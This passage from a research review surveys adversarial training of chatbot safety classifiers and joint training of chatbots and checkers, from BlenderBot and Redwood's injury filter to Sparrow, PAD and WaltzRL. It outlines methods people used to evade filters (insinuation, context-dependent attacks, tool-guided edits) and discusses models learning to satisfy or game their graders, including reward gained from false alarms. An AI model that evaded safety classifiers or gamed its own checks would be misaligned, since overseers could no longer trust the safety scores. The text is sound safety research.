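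As a control, the researchers trained a second series of classifiers on the same number of messages written without a classifier to beat. On held-out messages from all three attack rounds, the last classifier in this series had an F1 of 41.8%, compared with 67.6% for the last one trained on attacks. This comparison is fairer than one with the earlier attacked versions, which score zero on some of these messages by design because workers could submit only messages that those versions had passed. It still favours the classifier trained on attacks, because its training and test messages came from the same task. That classifier missed half of the offensive messages from the third round.

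After training on the attack data, the classifier raised more false alarms on ordinary text. For every 1,000 abusive Wikipedia comments in the test, the original classifier caught 815 and wrongly flagged about 140 harmless ones. After three rounds, it caught 861 and wrongly flagged about 345. The control classifier wrongly flagged about 180, so most of the extra false alarms seem to come from the attack data rather than from simply adding examples. F1 fell by only five points, which understates the increase in false alarms.

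In a fourth round, workers saw part of a conversation and had to continue it offensively. Their score rose from 1.60 to 2.89, although they faced the best classifier so far. (An appendix says 77% of attempts succeeded, which would imply a score well above 4, so one of the two figures is probably wrong. Both show the attacks getting easier.) The classifier had never learned to use context, and a message like "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless on its own but not as a reply to someone who has asked whether to hurt themselves. Retraining on 3,000 of these attacks gave an F1 of 66.4% with the conversation as input and 59.0% without it. The falling scores in the first three rounds had therefore measured resistance to one type of attack, because nobody had asked the workers to try attacks that depend on context.

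### Attacking the chatbot

A classifier trained only on what people write may miss the things that chatbots write. Chatbots in 2020 often gave offensive replies by agreeing with the user. For example, when a user said that he made fun of old people because they were gross, BlenderBot, Facebook's 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot, agreed that they were. Xu and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers attack chatbots directly in 14-turn conversations, and collected 5,784 dialogues with about 79,000 messages. The workers marked each reply as safe or unsafe and guessed what share of people would object to it.

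The workers' tactics made a large difference. Many began by swearing at the bot, which existing classifiers catch easily. After new instructions suggested asking open questions about sensitive subjects instead, the workers got more unsafe replies while writing fewer unsafe messages themselves. They also did better towards the end of a conversation, presumably because they had learned that bot's weaknesses. Workers who succeeded early were more likely to return, so the later data contained a larger share of effective attacks.

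Classifiers trained on the older data, including Dinan and colleagues' attack rounds, had an unsafe-class F1 of about 61% on held-out dialogues from this collection. Adding the new data raised it to 80.8%. A version that read only the last message reached 78.3%, so most of the gain came from learning what chatbots say when provoked rather than from reading earlier messages. Adding the new data lowered scores on the older tests by one or two points.

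Xu and colleagues then paired the same frozen BlenderBot with each of several classifiers. If the classifier flagged something, the system changed the subject. They had each system write the next reply in 180 conversations from the attack data and asked three people to judge each reply.

| Classifier in front of BlenderBot | Acceptable replies | Unacceptable replies out of 180 | Subject changes in ordinary chat |
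|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 81 | none |
| Dinan and colleagues' classifier | 78.2% | 39 | 4.9% |
| Same kinds of data, better pretrained model | 87.2% | 23 | 2.6% |
| Also trained on attacks against bots | 94.4% | 10 | 0.3% |

The last classifier let through fewer unsafe replies and also interrupted ordinary conversations less, which moving a threshold could not have achieved. Filtering didn't make the chatbot noticeably duller either. When people compared pairs of conversations and chose which speaker they would rather talk to at length, 47% chose the filtered bot and 53% the unfiltered one, which was not a statistically significant difference. Adding another classifier for topics such as politics, religion and drugs raised the share of acceptable replies to 96.6%, but the system then changed the subject in 4.8% of ordinary replies.

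These are good results, but 94.4% probably overestimates how well the system would hold up under attack. The 180 conversations were fixed in advance and came from attacks on six other versions of the bot, so nobody could look for the final classifier's own weaknesses. Dinan and colleagues' fourth round shows how much that can matter. The classifier also read the user's messages and changed the subject when one looked unsafe. Part of the improvement therefore came from filtering prompts, and the table doesn't show how much. Some of the remaining failures contain nothing that looks offensive. When asked whether it would kill someone if nobody could see, the bot answered that this was a tough question and that it didn't know if it could do it, and the classifier let the reply through.

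BlenderBot's weights stayed the same in all four rows, so the replies it proposed were as unsafe at the end as at the beginning. Xu and colleagues' "baked-in" generators were less safe than a two-stage system using the same classifier.

### Making a filter almost never fail

Ten unacceptable replies in 180 would be too many if each one could do serious harm. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether human attacks could be used to bring a filter's failure rate close to zero. They chose an artificial task that ordinary people could label. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, and a classifier had to reject any continuation that introduced a new injury. When the classifier rejected a sentence, the system sampled another, up to 100 times. The language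 model stayed fixed throughout the attacks.

The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled examples, and three rounds of attack followed. In the first, contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still scored as safe. People had to label all of these again, and only about a fifth contained an injury. In the third, contractors edited passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier, removing as many of the original examples as they added so that a larger dataset couldn't explain any improvement.

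Beating the final classifier took about twice as long as beating the original. Without the tool, contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to beat the original and 44 minutes to beat the final one. The second average comes from few attempts and could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 67 minutes. With the tool, the average rose from 13 to 26 minutes. Passages that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, so retraining had apparently left some old weaknesses in place without creating many new ones. This is reassuring because alternating training can easily make a model forget what it learned earlier.

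The researchers could not detect an improvement on ordinary text. They collected 100,033 new continuations, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these. Allowing for resampling, the researchers estimated that about 3.0 of every 100,000 sentences the system delivered would contain an injury with the original classifier and 2.2 with the final one, but the margins of error on both figures extend to zero. Even 100,000 labels were too few to tell whether the attack rounds had helped a little or not at all.

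Most of this reliability came from the threshold. The system rejected any sentence with an estimated injury probability above roughly 0.2%, which also discarded about a quarter of the harmless ones. That hardly matters in a story, where another sentence will do as well, and judges preferred the filtered continuations about as often as the unfiltered ones. It would matter much more for a chatbot answering a medical question, where resampling might produce only evasive replies. Ziegler and colleagues say that someone needs to test whether such strict thresholds work for open-ended generation.

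People could still find failures in the final classifier in under half an hour, though these looked milder than before. The worst passage in a sample that fooled the original classifier had one character telling another to look at his hand, then adding that it was the only one he had. The worst for the final classifier only implied that somebody's father had died. But one researcher rated only ten passages per classifier, and when the researchers used the tool themselves, they got much more explicit injuries past the final version, so the contractors' mild examples reflect how the contractors worked as well as what the classifier could catch.

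### Learning from the public

Members of the public may behave differently from paid attackers, who follow instructions. In August 2022, Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States, with a safety classifier that replaced flagged replies with a canned response. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), whose team overlapped with the one behind the 2020 attacks, described what they learned from the first three and a half months, which produced 227,637 conversations that users had agreed to share. They called their improved chatbot BlenderBot 3x.

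About a quarter of the conversations counted as adversarial, meaning that the deployed classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages. Crowdworkers judged a sample of the chatbot messages that users had received with the classifier running, and found 1.1% inappropriate overall, 0.6% in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones. Across the 2.8 million chatbot messages in the data, the overall rate would mean around 30,000 inappropriate ones. A developer relying on user reports would have missed nearly all of these classifier mistakes, because users marked only 2,272 replies as inappropriate, and crowdworkers considered 46% of those to be good.

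The team retrained the safety classifier on its old data plus labelled messages from the deployment. On held-out deployment messages, unsafe-class F1 rose from 51.4% to 98.4%. Part of that rise comes from how the data was collected. The old classifier had been running during the deployment, so the unsafe replies that reached users were ones it had missed, and the retrained classifier was tested on messages very similar to its training data. Xu and colleagues describe the results on older tests as similar, which was true of three of the four. On the fourth, Dinan and colleagues' attack messages, F1 fell from 86.2% to 78.7%, even though those messages were still in the training data. Retraining on one deployment's mistakes had apparently made the classifier worse at detecting an older type of attack.

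The team then trained the chatbot on these conversations. They labelled its messages using the updated safety classifier and a reward model, which was trained to predict whether people would call a reply good or bad. The chatbot learned to imitate the good messages and, through a method called the CRINGE loss, to make the bad ones less likely. The team ran three iterations of this, labelling the retrained chatbot's replies and adding them to the data between iterations. Before the second iteration, they noticed that the reward model was missing some poor replies, so they added hand-written rules to catch repeated phrases and bad punctuation, and from then on used only labels with a confidence above 80%. The procedure comes close to co-training, but they report no further retraining of the safety classifier between iterations, so the classifier was updated only once while the chatbot was updated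 three times.

Abusive users could have spoiled the data in two ways. Some gave false feedback, praising offensive replies or marking good ones as bad. The team compared each user's feedback with the predictions of a model trained on other data, and dropped everything from users who disagreed with it too often. This raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on about 23,000 careful labels from paid crowdworkers reached 88.8%, even though the public had supplied four times as many labels. The chatbot could also have learned to play along with people who were abusing it. When a user had written unsafe messages, the team therefore threw away the "good" examples from that user's conversations and kept only the bad ones.

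The chatbot improved with each iteration. Crowdworkers rated 85.3% of the original's replies as good, compared with 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% for the next three versions. The share they rated inappropriate was 1.3% for both the original and the first new version, then fell to 0.6% and 0.4%. In a new public trial, users marked 0.07% of the new chatbot's replies as inappropriate, compared with 0.15% for the old one. Both chatbots used the updated safety classifier, so the difference should come from the generator.

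The evidence on safety is still thin. The crowdworkers' test used only conversations that the team had judged safe, and the public trial covered 957 conversations with very few reports. For provocative conversations, the team tested smaller 3-billion-parameter versions and used the updated safety classifier instead of people to grade them. In the most adversarial group, the original scored 64.2% safe and the version trained on the reward model's labels scored 59.8%, so learning which replies people liked had not made the chatbot safer there. Versions that also learned to give canned replies in unsafe contexts scored above 99%, but the classifier that graded them was not held out from training, since it had picked out the unsafe examples they learned from.

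### Where human rounds reach their limits

One advantage of human rounds that automated loops struggle to match is that the labels don't come from a model whose mistakes the classifier could copy. The labels are still uncertain, especially on the examples that matter most. In Ziegler and colleagues' test data, two labellers disagreed on 0.4% of ordinary passages and 10.2% of attacks. Attackers push towards the boundary of the definition, so reasonable people disagree about many of the cases they find. A classifier trained on those cases partly learns where a particular group of workers placed the boundary. In Xu and colleagues' 2020 study, for example, the workers were all English speakers in the United States.

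The other advantage is that people think of new approaches. They switched from swearing to insinuation as soon as a classifier could catch the swearing, and once they could see the conversation, they relied on it to make their messages offensive. Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to write attacks. It mostly produced similar, harmless passages that one of their classifiers wrongly flagged, and they gave up on it. Automatic attackers have become much more capable since then, so this advantage is probably smaller now.

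The main weakness is the amount of human time required, which grows as the classifier improves. At 26 minutes per successful attack, 5,000 examples take about 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person, and attacks on the next classifier will take longer still. Human labelling is even less suited to measuring rare failures. Ziegler and colleagues would probably have needed a million or more labelled sentences to show reliably that a new classifier had halved a failure rate of two in 100,000. Measuring how long an attacker needs takes less work, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter a failure.

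The numbers are also dated. BlenderBot and the fan-fiction model lacked the kind of safety training that lets current chatbots refuse most crude provocations without a filter. The harms were insults and fictional injuries, which any careful reader can recognise. But only a chemist can judge whether a reply contains a working synthesis route for a nerve agent, and few chemists are available to label thousands of replies.

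## Experiments that train the chatbot on a classifier's verdicts

Improving a classifier doesn't change the chatbot whose replies it screens, so between 2020 and 2022, researchers at Facebook (later Meta), Google and DeepMind tried several ways to train the chatbot on a classifier's judgments. Most of these experiments kept the classifier frozen, so their results cover only the chatbot's side of joint training. Later experiments updated the classifier as well.

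### Baked-in safety

For their "baked-in" training in 2020, Xu and colleagues used a frozen classifier to flag training examples, then replaced the reply in each flagged example with a change of subject. They chose replacement over deletion because these chatbots often copied what users wrote, and one that had never seen abuse might repeat it. They compared the two methods on small chatbots of 400 million parameters, using Reddit conversations as prompts. A classifier flagged 15.9% of replies after training on unedited data, 5.8% after deletion and 0.05% after replacement. But the chatbot trained with replacement was nearly useless because it changed the subject far too often. Further training on ordinary polite dialogue made it talk normally again but raised the share of flagged replies to 13.2%. Mixing enough changes of subject into the polite dialogue lowered that share to 0.2%. So a chatbot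 can lose baked-in safety in the next stage of training unless that stage also includes safety examples.

The table shows the results for the full-size BlenderBot. The first two columns come from Reddit prompts. The third gives people's verdicts on the 180 conversations from the crowdworkers' attacks.

| Version | Flagged by a classifier | Changes of subject | Acceptable to people |
|---|---|---|---|
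| Original | 10.0% | none | 55.0% |
| Fine-tuned on edited data | 0.9% | 66.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained from scratch on edited data | 0.1% | 97.2% | 68.3% |
| Original, with the same classifier as a filter | not measured | not measured | 87.2% |

Much of the fall in flagged replies, from 10.0% to 0.9%, comes from the chatbot changing the subject. If the classifier flagged none of these changes of subject, it flagged about 2.7% of the other replies, which probably came from easier conversations. In the small-scale experiment, deleting every example with a flagged message or reply removed about 30% of the Reddit data. The chatbot changed the subject in 66.1% of its replies, so it did this roughly twice as often as the rule called for. The researchers could adjust this rate by changing how often edited examples appeared in training. One setting gave 29.3% changes of subject and 3.3% flagged replies.

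The chatbot trained from scratch had the fewest replies flagged by the classifier, but people found more of the fine-tuned chatbot's replies acceptable. The gap is only 13 replies in 180, which could be chance, and the prompts were different. Still, the chatbot with the fewest flagged replies is not necessarily the safest.

Neither version did as well as the unchanged chatbot with a filter. One likely reason is that the chatbot only learned to approximate the classifier's decisions. Another is that it was less cautious outside Reddit. In ordinary conversations with people it never changed the subject, whereas the filter did so in 2.6% of replies. Users found the fine-tuned chatbot about as engaging as the original.

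Most of the work that followed in 2022 tried to teach chatbots what was wrong with a bad reply instead of replacing it with a stock response. But in 2023, Meta returned to stock responses for some versions of BlenderBot 3x.

### DIRECTOR: one network that writes and judges

Ordinary language-model training gives a chatbot text to imitate, so it can't use replies labelled as bad. A separate classifier can get round this by scoring candidates for each next token while the chatbot writes, but FUDGE, a system of this kind, made BlenderBot almost nine times slower. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) combines the writing and the scoring in one network.

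DIRECTOR has a shared body and two output layers, called heads. The language head gives the probability of every possible next token, as in any language model. The classifier head estimates, for each of those tokens, how likely the text is to be safe if that token comes next. The training loss is

L = L_language + γ L_class

L_language = −Σ log P(next token | earlier tokens)

L_class = −Σ log P(correct label | tokens so far)

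The language loss uses ordinary conversations. The classification loss, weighted by γ, uses text that people had labelled safe or unsafe, including Dinan and colleagues' attack messages and the conversations in which crowdworkers provoked chatbots. Neither collection includes DIRECTOR's own replies. Each training step takes a batch from one collection or the other and updates the shared body and the relevant head. Co-training instead alternates between two models.

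When DIRECTOR writes a reply, it combines the two heads:

P(token) = P_language(token) × P_safe(token)^γ / Z

Z again makes the probabilities add up to one, and γ can take a different value here than in training. Suppose only two tokens could follow "You are a". The language head gives "fool" a probability of 0.6 and "friend" 0.4, and the classifier head gives them safety scores of 0.2 and 0.9. With γ = 1, the products are 0.12 and 0.36, so "fool" has a 25% chance of appearing instead of 60%. With γ = 5, the value Arora and colleagues used for their best safety model, its chance falls below 0.1%. With γ = 0, the classifier head has no effect and DIRECTOR generates text like an ordinary language model. Anyone who has the weights can switch the protection off this way, just as they could remove a separate filter.

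The test prompts were abusive comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. A separate classifier rated 60.7% of the original chatbot's replies as safe, compared with 90.3% of DIRECTOR's. In ordinary conversation, DIRECTOR's replies were about as close to human ones as the original's, but writing one took 0.32 seconds instead of 0.23. In a version with 3 billion parameters, the share of safe replies rose by a similar amount, from 56.1% to 86.2%.

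Joint training accounted for a large part of this. When the researchers froze the language model and trained only the classifier head, 77.5% of replies were safe. They attribute the difference to a weaker classifier, because its single added layer could only use features the network had learned for predicting text. Joint training made little difference in a parallel experiment on chatbots that contradict themselves, where the frozen version scored 91.4% and the jointly trained one 92.1%.

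The grading classifier was not used to train DIRECTOR, but it had learned from the same labelled datasets, so the two could easily make the same mistakes. One of the comparison systems also used this classifier as a reranker, to choose among several candidate replies from the original chatbot. That system scored only 74.6%, even though the same classifier chose and graded its replies, so there must often have been no acceptable candidate to choose.

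People also judged replies to 150 of the prompts, which had been chosen for their abusiveness. They considered 107 of DIRECTOR's replies (71%) safe, compared with 54 of the original chatbot's (36%). The improvement was about as large as it had been in the classifier's scores, but people rated both chatbots roughly 20 points less safe than the classifier had. This is the best evidence in the study because it confirms that DIRECTOR was safer and shows how much a classifier's score can overstate safety.

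Researchers have continued to steer chatbots token by token. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) does so with a toxicity predictor trained on two million rated texts. DIRECTOR's practical drawback is that developers have to alter the network before they can use it. Meta's next method needed only a different loss function.

### CRINGE: learning from bad replies, then from its own

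Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, train a chatbot on good and bad replies together. (The name stands for "contrastive iterative negative generation".) The chatbot learns to imitate the good replies in the usual way. For each token of a bad reply, the method picks an alternative from the five other tokens that the chatbot currently rates most highly. Let s⁻ be the chatbot's raw score for the bad token and s⁺ its score for the alternative. The loss on that token is

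L_bad = −log[ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s⁻)) ] = log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

and the total is L = L_good + α L_bad, where α sets how much the bad examples count. If the bad token scores 3 and the alternative scores 1, the loss is about 2.13. Once training has reversed the gap, so that the alternative leads by 2, the loss is only 0.13 and there is little left to correct.

The chatbot supplies the alternative itself, so nobody has to write a better reply. That alternative can be just as bad, and Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a chatbot that already makes reasonable suggestions. Having an alternative seems to help. In their tests, one pass of CRINGE reached 94.5% safe replies, compared with 86.7% for unlikelihood training, an older method that lowers the probability of bad tokens without promoting any particular replacement.

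The method can then go on to use the chatbot's own replies:

1. Train the chatbot on the human-labelled examples.
2. Have it answer the prompts from the training data.
3. Have a frozen classifier label each answer good or bad.
4. Add the labelled answers to the training data and train again.

Adolphs and colleagues trained the chatbot on human labels, then trained it again with its own answers, labelled by the classifier, added to the data. The share of safe replies rose from 94.5% to 99.9%, and replies in ordinary conversation stayed as close to human ones as before. This procedure resembles a round of co-training, except that the classifier never changes and no person or independent judge checks its labels.

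Some of the published examples suggest how the chatbot reached this result. It told one abusive user "I'm sorry you feel that way. Do you have any pets?" and then mentioned its cat. That's a reasonable answer to an insult, but it also changes the subject, much like the replies in baked-in training. A test of abusive prompts and friendly small talk wouldn't reveal whether the chatbot also deflected serious questions on sensitive subjects.

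### When the training classifier also does the grading

The bigger problem with the 99.9% figure is that the classifier that labelled the chatbot's answers in step 3 also labelled replies as safe or unsafe in the final test. If the chatbot writes an insult in polite language and the classifier passes it, the insult goes into the training data as a good reply, and the chatbot learns to write more like it. The same classifier then counts those insults as safe in the test.

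The first training pass has less of this problem because its labels came from people. The circularity begins with the second pass, when the score rises from 94.5% to 99.9%. That rise is good evidence that the chatbot learned to satisfy the classifier, but much weaker evidence that the chatbot became safer.

Xu and colleagues had warned about a similar mistake two years earlier. They wrote that a two-stage system "will appear to be perfect" if the classifier that grades it is also its filter. If a different classifier grades it, the result depends heavily on how similar the two classifiers are. They therefore recommended human judges for such systems, but considered classifier scores reasonable for chatbots that run without a filter. That group seems to include CRINGE, but CRINGE learned from the classifier's labels during training, so the same argument applies to it.

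An appendix to *The Cringe Loss* provides a partial check. Adolphs and colleagues graded the replies again with Perspective API, an outside service that scores text for toxicity. The table gives the share of replies that each grader classified as safe. The DIRECTOR row comes from their own new training run, so its figures aren't comparable with those in the original DIRECTOR study.

| Chatbot | Classifier used in CRINGE training | Perspective API |
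|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.4% | 77.2% |
| Unlikelihood training | 86.7% | 93.8% |
| CRINGE, first pass | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| CRINGE, second pass | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| DIRECTOR, new run | 95.2% | 100.0% |

The second pass also helps when Perspective grades the replies. The number it flags per 1,000 falls from 25 to 1, while the number flagged by the training classifier falls from 55 to 1. So the chatbot had not simply learned to exploit peculiarities of the training classifier. If it had, Perspective should have flagged many unsafe replies that the training classifier missed.

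The choice of grader affects which method looks best. With the training classifier as grader, CRINGE leads DIRECTOR by almost five points. With Perspective, the two are level on the test prompts, and CRINGE leads by about two points on a separate validation set (99.6% against 97.7%). Unlike DIRECTOR, CRINGE learned from the training classifier's labels, so grading with that classifier probably favours CRINGE.

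Perspective's scores can't establish how safe the chatbot is, either. Perspective rated 77.2% of the original chatbot's replies safe, compared with 59.4% for the training classifier, so it seems more lenient and may miss many of the same subtle insults. People rated 71% of DIRECTOR's replies to this kind of prompt safe, while a classifier rated about 90% safe. A similar gap for CRINGE would mean far more than one reply in 1,000 was unsafe.

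Another CRINGE experiment avoids the problem by comparing the chatbot's replies with ones that people wrote. It used general feedback on conversations instead of safety labels. The second pass brought no overall gain, and on unfamiliar topics the replies moved slightly further from the human ones. The researchers suspect overfitting was the cause. The task is too different to support many conclusions about safety, but the result suggests that a second pass isn't always worthwhile.

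*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) had already found that automatic toxicity scores do not always match what people perceive as toxic. It warned that once the scores are very low, lowering them further might only worsen the side effects. It also found that a toxicity classifier's biases can pass into the language model.

Grading the replies with a second classifier takes little work and reveals when a chatbot has learned to get good scores from only one. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* uses Perspective as its main grader and repeats the test with an openly available classifier, partly because Perspective's scores can change over time. Both classifiers ranked the methods the same way. But two classifiers can share a mistake, so people still have to grade some of the replies.

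Meta went on to use CRINGE in BlenderBot 3x, whose results on safety were mixed.

### LaMDA and Sparrow

Two larger projects from the same period used people as the final judges. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google chatbot of up to 137 billion parameters that writes replies and also scores them. To score a candidate reply, the system adds the word "UNSAFE" after it, and the model predicts whether the next text is a 0 or a 1. This takes very little extra computation, because the model has already processed the conversation and the reply.

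The model learned to score replies from crowdworkers' labels on about 8,000 conversations, some of which were deliberate attempts to provoke it. When it answers a user, it discards candidate replies with poor safety scores and picks the one with the best quality score from the rest. It also scored 2.5 million turns of old dialogue, and the researchers trained it to write replies like the 800,000 that passed on both safety and quality. This resembles the deletion method from the baked-in experiments, with the chatbot acting as its own classifier.

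Crowdworkers judged 88.0% of the largest model's replies to provocative prompts safe before this training and 94.6% after it. A final version that could also look up facts reached 95.2%. Model size alone made much less difference, since a model with 2 billion parameters scored 84.8% before the training. The 94.6% includes the effect of filtering candidates, so it doesn't show how much safer the unfiltered replies became. Zhou and colleagues' 2024 system has a similar shared design.

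Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, as described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They wrote 23 rules for it, such as not making threats and not giving financial advice. In each test conversation, a person tried to make Sparrow break one particular rule and then recorded whether it had. A classifier learned from these records to estimate whether Sparrow had broken a given rule in a conversation. Sparrow's reward combined the classifier's scores with those of a model that predicted which replies people would prefer, and it included the usual KL penalty.

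All these models began as copies of the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The researchers froze its lower 64 layers and trained separate versions of the top 16, which saved a lot of memory. The chatbot and its classifier therefore shared most of their layers, but not the ones that training changed.

Asking about specific rules produced better labels. Two people judging the same conversation agreed more often about specific rules than about whether it was harmful in general (0.53 against 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, a classifier trained on the rule labels ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a classifier trained only on "safe" or "unsafe" labels for the same data.

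In the final tests, people tried to make Sparrow break a specific rule and succeeded in 8% of conversations. Sparrow sampled eight candidate replies and used the classifier and the preference model to choose one, so the 8% again reflects both training and filtering. A version trained only on people's preferences broke rules more often than the original chatbot. The version also trained on rule scores and provocative conversations broke them least often, and people still preferred its replies to the original's. The Qwen Team also had to balance safety and helpfulness in its 2025 experiment, which rewarded both.

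The training did not help with every rule. Sparrow was no better at avoiding stereotypes, subtle slights, insults, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected fewer labels for these rules to protect the raters. They also suspect that Sparrow found convincing web pages to support its medical answers, and that the people choosing preferred replies often didn't know the rules. A reward model trained on those choices can therefore favor replies that the rule classifier is meant to penalize.

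Some harms only show up across many replies, so a classifier that reads one conversation at a time can't detect them. For example, a chatbot that rarely mentions women when users ask about notable scientists may never break the rule against stereotypes. Reinforcement learning raised Sparrow's average bias score from 0.05 to 0.10 on ambiguous questions about people from different social groups, apparently in large part because Sparrow became less willing to answer "I don't know".

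Sparrow's classifier stayed fixed while the chatbot trained against it, but was retrained between rounds. As the chatbot improved, people attacked the new versions, and the researchers added the results to the data for the next classifier and the next chatbot. People supplied the labels throughout. Sparrow is the closest of these systems to co-training, but its main published comparisons are between training methods rather than successive rounds, so they don't show how much retraining the classifier contributed.

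## Experiments that train the chatbot and its reply checker together

Three later systems, PAD (2024), WaltzRL (2025) and TriPlay-RL (2026), train both the chatbot and the model that checks its replies. Their developers measured more of the process than Sparrow's developers did.

The systems differ in what the chatbot learns from. PAD teaches the chatbot to recognise unsafe replies, without giving it a reward to maximise. WaltzRL rewards the chatbot when a frozen outside classifier approves its replies. In TriPlay-RL, the reward comes from the chatbot's own checker, which keeps learning. So only TriPlay-RL's chatbot could earn more reward by evading its own checker, while WaltzRL's could earn more by evading the outside classifier.

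### PAD: a chatbot that learns to judge its own replies

Zhou and colleagues built PAD, a system that uses a single model to answer users and check replies. The chatbot and an attacker both start as Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters and some safety training. The researchers keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of extra weights for each.

In each iteration, the attacker receives a statement that breaks one of seven rules, such as the rules against insults or illegal advice, and tries to get the chatbot to agree with it. The attacker adjusts its next message after each reply. Three runs of three turns for each of 200 statements produce 1,800 replies. ShieldLM, the fixed judge, labels every reply and writes a reason. The researchers first tried GPT-4 as the judge, but it kept refusing to judge the material. The chatbot then learns to reproduce ShieldLM's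 label and reason. The attacker learns by DPO from pairs of its own messages about the same statement, where the better message is the one that drew an unsafe reply.

Zhou and colleagues ran two full iterations and then updated the chatbot a third time. They tested every version on 56 statements, again with three runs of three turns, so each share in the table's last column is out of 504 replies. The recall and precision figures come from a separate test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe replies.

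| Version of the chatbot | Recall on unsafe replies | Precision | Unsafe replies to the strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.3% | 75.8% | 35.3% |
| After update 1 | 60.6% | 96.3% | 28.4% |
| After update 2 | 74.2% | 93.3% | 12.5% |
| After update 3 | 76.5% | 98.1% | 11.9% |

The chatbot wrote the replies in the last column without checking them, so learning to judge replies had made it write safer ones. A version trained on safe answers from ChatGPT did worse than the original, with 40.1% of its replies unsafe. But those answers came from an existing dataset, not the attacker's conversations, so the two trained versions differ in data as well as task.

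The third update lowered the number of unsafe replies only from 63 to 60, even though it was the first to use conversations with the strongest attacker, the same one as in the test. Two rounds may not always be enough, though, because the third update helped a lot in a second experiment, which used a single rule against gender bias and statements written by the original model. The unsafe share in that experiment was 25.8% both before and after the first update, 12.4% after the second, and 3.6% after the third.

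With its rewriting and rejection steps switched on, the final chatbot gave the strongest attacker 12 unsafe replies out of 504, or 2.4%. The original model gave 178 unsafe replies without these steps and 20 with them, so adding the steps achieved most of the reduction without any training.

Training did make the checks reject far fewer safe replies. The original model rejected 39.2% of queries and the final version 11.25%. Zhou and colleagues report that safe replies made up 19.3% for the original model and 6.6% for the final version, but don't make clear whether these are shares of the rejections or of all queries. Wrongful rejections fell about tenfold if they are shares of the rejections, and about threefold if they are shares of all queries. The paper gives no rejection rate for ordinary conversation, where over-refusal would matter most.

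Long conversations remained a weakness. By the third turn, 34 of the 56 statements had drawn at least one unsafe reply from the final chatbot when it ran without checks, compared with 50 for the original. The gap between the two shrank from 41 percentage points on the first turn to 29 by the third. Earlier mistakes seem to be part of the cause. When the final chatbot continued conversations that the original had begun, the share of statements with an unsafe reply by the second turn rose from 41.1% to 57.1%. Rewriting and rejecting replies reduced the number of statements with an unsafe reply by the third turn from 34 to 12.

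These results come from one small model and a small test. The recall figures are consistent with a test containing 132 unsafe replies, of which the final version caught 101. Zhou and colleagues don't name a separate judge for the tests, so ShieldLM probably labelled the test replies as well as the training data. If so, recall measures how well the chatbot reproduces ShieldLM's labels.

The gains on other prompts were smaller. The researchers trained the system in Chinese and also tested it on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests in English. Without checks, the share of unsafe replies fell from 8.7% for the original chatbot to 5.0% for the final version. GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, compared the safe replies from both and rated the final version's better 60% of the time and the original's better 36% of the time. The final version's reply often won because the original had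 said very little.

### WaltzRL: a checker that suggests a better reply

PAD discards a reply as a last resort. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that instead generates feedback on how the chatbot can repair it. The system, WaltzRL, has a conversation model and a feedback model. Both start as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but have separate weights.

The conversation model writes a draft. The feedback model reads the question and the draft, writes reasoning that the conversation model is never shown, and sets two flags, one for an unsafe draft and one for a needless refusal. If both flags are off, the user gets the draft. If either is on, the conversation model receives the feedback model's suggestion and writes a new reply. In the experiments, the conversation model rewrote its reply at most once per question, so nothing checked the second reply.

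In one example, a user asked about legitimate ways to disguise the source of income, and the conversation model refused. The feedback model set the refusal flag and suggested discussing options such as blind trusts in general terms, which the conversation model did in its second reply. A filter that only blocks replies could not have improved the first draft, because it was already a refusal.

#### The reward for useful feedback

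The conversation model earns 1 for a reply that is neither unsafe nor a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. WildGuard decides whether a reply is harmful and whether it is a refusal, and the researchers know from the source of each prompt whether a refusal was needless. The feedback model earns

reward = 0.65 × improvement × label + 0.25 × label + 0.1 × format

"Improvement" is the second reply's reward minus the draft's. "Label" is 1 if both flags match the verdict from WildGuard and the prompt's source, and 0 otherwise. "Format" is 1 if a program can read the output. When the feedback model correctly flags an unsafe draft, it receives the full 1.0 if the second reply is acceptable and 0.35 if that reply is still unsafe.

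Multiplying the improvement by the label keeps the flags accurate, which matters because they determine when the feedback model intervenes. When Zhang and colleagues removed every label term, the suggestions still improved replies, but the flags became less accurate.

Training has two stages. In the first, the conversation model stays frozen while the feedback model learns to set its flags. In the second, both models update at every step, on batches of 32 prompts, and the researchers drop the 0.25 term. By then most drafts are acceptable, so a feedback model rewarded for correct flags could do well by passing nearly every draft. Theory predicts this scarcity of unsafe examples, which appeared here within a single training run.

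As a side effect of dropping the term, the formula now gives the feedback model a reward of 0.1 on a good draft whether it passes the draft or raises a false alarm. Even a false alarm that makes the reply worse does not lower the reward, because the wrong label sets the whole improvement term to zero. On a bad draft, a correct flag can add another 0.65. When a draft's quality is unclear, flagging it can therefore raise the feedback model's reward but not lower it, and only the KL penalty discourages flagging.

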